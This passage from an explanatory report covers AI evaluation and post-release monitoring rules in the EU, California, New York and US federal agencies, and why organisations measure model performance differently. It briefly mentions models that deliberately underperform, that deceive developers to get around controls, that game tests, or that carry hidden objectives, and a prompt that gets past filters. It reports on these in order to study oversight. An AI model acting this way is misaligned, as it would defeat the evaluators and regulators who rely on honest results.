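Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which the article doesn't name. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

### What the Code of Practice adds

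The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that such codes have limited legal effect and that signing one doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

Of these rules, the Code comes closest to setting a standard for evaluation quality for models with systemic risk. Signatories promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They also promise to elicit a model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code doesn't set a sample size or a maximum margin of error, so two signatories could still get different results for the same risk.

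The Code also asks signatories to monitor models after release to check whether systemic risks are still acceptable. Systemic risks include help with biological weapons and loss of human control, but not everyday mistakes. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving log analysis. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model and update the report if something seriously undermines their case that the model is safe. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

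### Monitoring high-risk systems

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing performance data for as long as a system is in use. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions for use. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, which authorities can inspect but the public can't.

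The article prescribes no metric, sample size or frequency. The Commission was going to impose a common template for the plan, but the Omnibus removed that power to give providers more flexibility. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The Omnibus calls this template voluntary. Two makers of similar hiring tools could therefore monitor them with different questions and graders and both comply, even if their results weren't comparable.

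The Omnibus also changed the dates, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Requirements for | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates cover the sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Article 72 and the incident rules in Article 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus didn't postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists both articles as applying to systems in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026.

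That reading of the dates is fair, but it has little practical effect, because providers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's timeline doesn't include high-risk systems in the enforcement that began in August 2026. For most purposes, both duties will start on the new dates.

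A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt from the rules for years if its design didn't change, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus's explanation of the exemption gives no test for whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change.

### When does a drop in accuracy become a serious incident?

Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

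- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. It also treats performance below the level stated in a system's technical file as a malfunction. But the provider has to report the drop only if it leads to a listed harm. Indirect harm counts, such as harm to a patient whose doctor chose the wrong treatment because a system misread a medical image. The draft doesn't specify how large a drop must be to count as "significant". The Act required guidance by August 2025, but no final version appears to be public.

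The draft also excludes harm caused by use that is both wrong and unexpected. This exclusion could be hard to apply to chatbots. Participants in the British medical trial often left out necessary information, and a provider could hardly call such a common omission unexpected.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. During the investigation, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before informing the authorities. The draft says such alterations could include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. If a provider of a high-risk system wanted to respond to a serious incident with a quick change to the system prompt, like the one OpenAI made to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, it should tell the authority first and keep a copy of the faulty version.

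### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

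The law requires a report to the state after a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm (the law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident)
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
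- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of the computing power they use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main remaining difference in incident reporting is the deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

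| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying model (with some exceptions) |
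| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |

None of the four rules prescribes a way to measure the fault. According to IRMI, a New York report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer could complete the report without giving an error rate. New York's financial regulator can make more detailed rules, and its reporting system will also accept reports from the public.

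The public will see very little of what companies report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the text on CounselStack. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summaries may include the number of incidents companies reported, but they won't cover incidents that nobody noticed.

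Congress or the courts could still override both state laws, though neither appears to have done so yet. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review, but a president can't repeal a state law by order. Davis Polk notes that New York's regulator can accept federal rules as an alternative way to meet the state's reporting duty.

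### Federal agencies

The main federal monitoring rule, memorandum M-25-21, applies to the government's own agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" uses of AI, in which the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. National security systems are exempt.

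Agencies had until April 2026 to put the memorandum's minimum practices in place. They must test such a system before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards, with periodic human review. The monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system and in how people use it. If a system doesn't meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it. The memorandum lets each agency choose which tests to run and how often. Agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but they don't have to publish every monitoring result.

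The federal framework of June 2026 is voluntary and covers the government's access to leading models before release, so it creates no duty to monitor a model afterwards.

### A silent update that makes an assistant less accurate

Suppose that on 7 December 2026, a large American developer updates the model behind a popular assistant without telling anyone. Accuracy on everyday questions falls from 80% to 77%. Millions of people get slightly worse answers, but nobody suffers a reportable injury.

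| Rule | What the update triggers |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | The developer updates the technical file and the information for companies that build on the model |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | No incident report; a new risk assessment only if the change undermines the safety case |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Nothing, because the assistant isn't high-risk |
| SB 53 | A transparency report if this is a "substantially modified" frontier model; no incident report |
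| RAISE Act | Nothing before 1 January 2027, and no incident report after that date either |
| M-25-21 | Nothing for the developer; an agency with a high-impact use should detect the change |
| Federal framework of June 2026 | No monitoring or reporting duty |

Even if the developer met the duties that do apply, users might not learn of the 3-point fall. The developer gives the technical file to the AI Office only on request, and California's transparency report covers matters such as a model's intended uses and catastrophic risks. If the developer had changed only the system prompt or the serving software, as in several of Anthropic's faults, it could argue that the model was the same and that neither document needed updating. Contract or consumer law might help some customers, for instance if the developer had sold them a pinned version and then changed it.

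The result would be different for a high-risk system. Suppose a software company launches a hiring tool in 2028 that runs on the same developer's model, and a silent update makes the tool worse at judging applications. The company is the tool's provider, so Article 72 requires it to have monitoring that could reveal the decline. If accuracy falls below the level the Act requires, the company must correct the tool and tell the employers who use it. It would have to report a serious incident only if the decline led to a listed harm, such as large-scale discrimination against one ethnic group.

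The software company would need information from the model's developer to find the cause. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The software company could use that agreement to ask for notice of every model update and time to rerun its tests.

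## Why do organisations still measure in different ways?

The law mostly lets companies choose how to measure their AI systems, and their choices differ for both good and bad reasons. They see different parts of the same system, have different budgets, and may lose business if they publish certain results. In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues sort the obstacles people describe into five groups: a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility, the pace of change, weak incentives, and shortages of money and staff.

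### Reported obstacles and measured practice

The evidence comes from 87 papers and three online workshops in spring 2025. The two small workshops had 33 federal experts and 26 outside experts, and the large one had 157 attendees, who could choose several roles. About 84 of them called themselves academic researchers, and about 42 said they deploy or distribute AI systems. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The review of papers began with a few that NIST's experts had suggested.

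This is a good way to find obstacles, but it can't show how common they are. One attendee said that many organisations don't check whether people are using customised models to make child sexual abuse material. To find out how many, someone would have to sample organisations and inspect what each one monitors. No one appears to have published such a survey.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published test results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%.

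These figures probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The 5% threshold does not account for chance, which matters on small tests. Some of the data came from leaderboards, so a setting missing from the database may appear in an accompanying paper. Even so, a reader checking a published score will usually find neither a second score nor the details needed to produce one.

### One wrong answer, four sets of records

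Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat, when the policy allows 30. The shop built the assistant on an open model and pays a cloud host to run it. Each party can record a different part of what happened.

| Party | What it can record | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Its own tests of the original weights | The conversation, the system prompt and the host's software |
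| Cloud host | The text going in and out (if its contract allows), the copy of the weights and any server errors | The shop's current policy, and what the customer did next |
| Shop | The conversation, the system prompt, the documents the assistant looked up and any complaint | Changes to the weights or the serving software |
| Customer | The answer, and what happened when she took the coat back | Everything behind the screen |

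If the assistant looked up an old copy of the policy, the shop can find the cause in its own records. But if the host has switched to a compressed copy of the model, the shop may see only that wrong answers have become more common. The developer might recognise the fault but may never hear about them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large comparison of AI agents, that some providers replace the weights behind an address without notice, and that intermediaries such as OpenRouter may by default serve differently compressed copies under one name.

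A developer that runs its closed model on its own servers has one less gap in its information, but it still depends on its business customers for some of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. IBM and Writer, two of the highest scorers, disclosed that they lack information from their customers about how much people use their models and what for. Customers may be unable to provide it because their logs can contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent. If an employee uses a chatbot through a personal account, the employer has no log to share.

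Contracts could require each company to pass on what the others need. The EU's AI Act will require such agreements for high-risk systems, but it is too early to judge the results. Public change logs are a more modest remedy, and all 13 companies in the index publish one. But six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, don't disclose how they number and retire versions, so a customer may have trouble matching a change to the model it uses.

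### Access for outside researchers

Researchers outside these companies see even less. Users' conversations are private, and public collections such as WildChat are only a partial substitute. Companies also treat many details of their models as trade secrets. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help with something harmful may have to break the company's terms of service, and could lose their account or face legal action.

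An evaluator's access can determine what they find. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One failed team is weak evidence, and searching for a planted objective is an unusual task, but the result makes it more plausible that competent evaluators with different access could reach different conclusions. Time also matters, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

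One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith. Wan and colleagues scored companies on seven criteria for monitoring after release, which covered safe harbours, rewards for reporting flaws and a clear reporting procedure, among other things. The companies averaged 43%. IBM met all seven criteria, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. A company gets the safe-harbour point for publishing its policy, so the score doesn't show whether researchers are any safer. There appear to be no published results on whether safe harbours have led to more or better research.

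Reporting a flaw is also harder than it should be. Workshop attendees didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole, and the literature NIST reviewed describes how no central body receives such reports. If a prompt gets past the filters of five companies' models, the researcher who discovers it may have to find and follow five procedures, and a company that gets no report stays exposed.

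To protect trade secrets, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, a company would tell outside evaluators whether its own tests had given conflicting results, perhaps only by answering yes or no. At a higher level, it would share its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. It could black out sensitive details that aren't central to the results.

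Companies can sometimes share more than they first think. A study of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models' weights found that, by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. When Wan and colleagues asked about this a year later, 8 of their 13 companies disclosed their measures, some for the first time. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The two groups of companies differ, so the counts can't be read as a trend, but the request clearly had some effect.

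### Who gains from publishing failures?

Suppose two companies' assistants both fail in 0.1% of replies, but the first company's judge catches 90% of the failures and the second's catches 20%. Ignoring false alarms, the first company will report 90 failures per 100,000 replies and the second will report 20. A third company that doesn't check for failures will have none to report. Customers who compare the published figures will prefer the second company to the first, and the first will look even worse if it improves its judge.

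What companies disclose fits this incentive. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help companies sell their models, while evidence of risk could help people sue them. That is plausible, but risk tests are also harder to design, and publishing some results could help attackers.

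*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 model cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Technical categories appeared in over 90% of the cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Developers also focus on different subjects. Among the reports on five leading models, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, and Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on matters such as whether the model games its tests. The number of problems in each report therefore depends partly on how hard the company looked for them.

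Developers can also choose benchmarks on which their models do well, or write their own. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues give the example of BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic built and used to evaluate Claude Fable 5. An outside evaluation helps only if readers can compare its methods with the developer's. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' results came with none of the basic settings needed to rerun the tests, and the outside evaluators' results came with 16.6% of them on average.

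Public rankings are meant to change the incentive by embarrassing companies that disclose little. This seemed to work in 2024, when companies were asked to submit their own reports for the index. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. In 2025, 7 companies submitted reports, down from 14, and the average score fell to about 41.

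We can't tell how much of that fall reflects greater secrecy, because both the questions and the group of companies changed. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the organisers made some of the others stricter. Some disclosures did stop, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM scored 95, so a company can be open despite commercial pressure. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do. Yet one of the companies that declined to take part said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms focused on business customers.

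### The price of a good test

Organisations with less money use fewer questions, fewer runs or cheaper settings, so their results can differ from richer organisations' results even when all of them want to measure the same thing. Agents are particularly expensive to test because they may call the model many times during one task. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. That paid for only one run of each combination of model and scaffold. Five runs of each, enough for a first look at reliability, would have cost about $200,000.

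*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a typical cost of $3.26 per task for a set of 50 software-repair tasks, with a range of $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and scaffold. In the earlier example, detecting a fall of 3 points took 864 shared questions. Running both versions of an agent on that many tasks would cost about $5,600 at the typical price and $55,000 at the highest. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes another set of tests in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold, largely because of the scaffold.

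Falling prices don't solve the problem for anyone who has to test the newest models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that, from April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, while the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18. The leading models cost more to run because they keep getting bigger and reasoning for longer. If a test costs $100 today, a cheaper model might get the same score for $10 to $20 next year, but testing next year's best model would cost $300 to $1,800. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a price of $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

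Researchers have tried to make tests cheaper by leaving out tasks that reveal little. If almost every agent passes a task, or almost none does, the result hardly helps to separate them. With *p* as the share of agents that pass, a simple measure of how informative a task is would be:

information = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when half the agents pass and 0.09 when 90% do. Ndzomga therefore kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The shorter tests preserved rankings well. Even when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, the best methods of choosing tasks put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. They were much worse at predicting an agent's score on the full test.

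A company choosing between two agents could reasonably use such a test. But it would be a poor way to monitor an agent already in use, because the company might not notice an update that made the agent fail easy tasks. The method also doesn't work for every benchmark. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four tasks in the middle range.

*EarlyEval* (2026) keeps all the tasks but predicts during each attempt whether the agent will succeed, and stops the attempt once the prediction is confident enough. On three benchmarks, this took substantially fewer steps while largely preserving success rates and rankings. An agent that often recovers late, or makes its worst mistakes at the end, could get a misleading score.

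Sharing software saves staff time as well as money. According to Kapoor and colleagues, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week, and their common software reduced this to hours. It also let them compare models that had rarely been tested with the same scaffold. Earlier work had done this for four or more of their models on only two of the nine benchmarks. But if many organisations use the same software, a mistake in it can affect all their results. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs that one scaffold for tau-bench had leaked test data, and they had to discard its results.

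### Standards that age

NIST held its monitoring workshops in spring 2025, stopped adding papers that June and published its report in March 2026. Its separate draft on automated tests is not yet final. Over the same period, developers released several generations of models. Rao and colleagues cite a paper warning that standards written today probably won't be sufficient in a year.

The more detailed an instruction is, the sooner it goes out of date. OpenAI broke several scaffolds used by Kapoor and colleagues when it removed one setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini. A standard that required this setting would have become impossible to follow, but a rule to publish all settings would still have worked.

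Updating a measure can make its results hard to compare with earlier ones, as the transparency index shows. Under the old questions, a company could get a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation", which is no use to a customer. The old questions also did not cover newer subjects such as the protocols that agents use. Replacing the questions made the index more useful for judging companies in 2025, but made most of its results impossible to compare with those from 2024. The organisers could have scored every company on both sets of questions for one year, but that would have added a lot of work to an edition that already took a year to produce.

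### Which differences are worth keeping?

Rao and colleagues list as a barrier that monitoring depends on how a model is used, and one attendee complained that separate metrics for every use make shared tools hard to build. But much of this variation is sensible. A hospital whose assistant advises patients should count missed emergencies, have doctors check the cases and investigate after a single serious miss. The shop can take a random sample of refund promises and wait for a pattern before investigating. If both reported "accuracy" on the same general questions, their scores would be easy to compare but of little use to either. Variety also helps because companies that all ran the same tests would miss the same faults.

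Organisations also calculate failure rates differently for reasons unrelated to use or risk. Suppose two similar shops each check 1,000 conversations, each with five replies from the assistant, and find ten false refund promises, all in different conversations. The assistants performed equally well, but one shop divides by conversations and reports a failure rate of 1%, while the other divides by replies and reports 0.2%.

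One can tell the two kinds apart by asking what fact about the use, the users or the possible harm explains the choice.

| What differs | A good reason | No good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a failure | A hospital and a shop face different harms | Two shops draw the line differently and don't publish where |
| Prompt | Each company tests the system prompt it will use | Two public leaderboards use different prompts and publish neither |
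| Number of runs | An agent that acts without approval needs more | The evaluator didn't think about chance |
| Alarm threshold | The worst failures need a faster response | Staff kept the monitoring software's default |
| Unit of the rate | Users show how many people are affected, and messages show how much there is to review | The report gives a percentage without stating of what |

Cost partly justifies differences in measurement. A charity that can afford only 100 questions has a good reason to use a small test, but its score will be less precise than one from a larger test. If it publishes a confidence interval, readers can allow for this.

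Readers can judge whether evaluators had a good reason to measure differently only when the evaluators publish their choices. Reuel and colleagues built software that gathers what evaluators have already published, because few people adopted earlier schemes that required filling in forms. The software can flag a missing setting but can't recover it, and for the typical benchmark it could fill only 10.7% of the fields. None of the results it collected for agent benchmarks included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's work. When two organisations publish different scores for the same agent, a reader of these records therefore can't judge whether the difference in method was justified.
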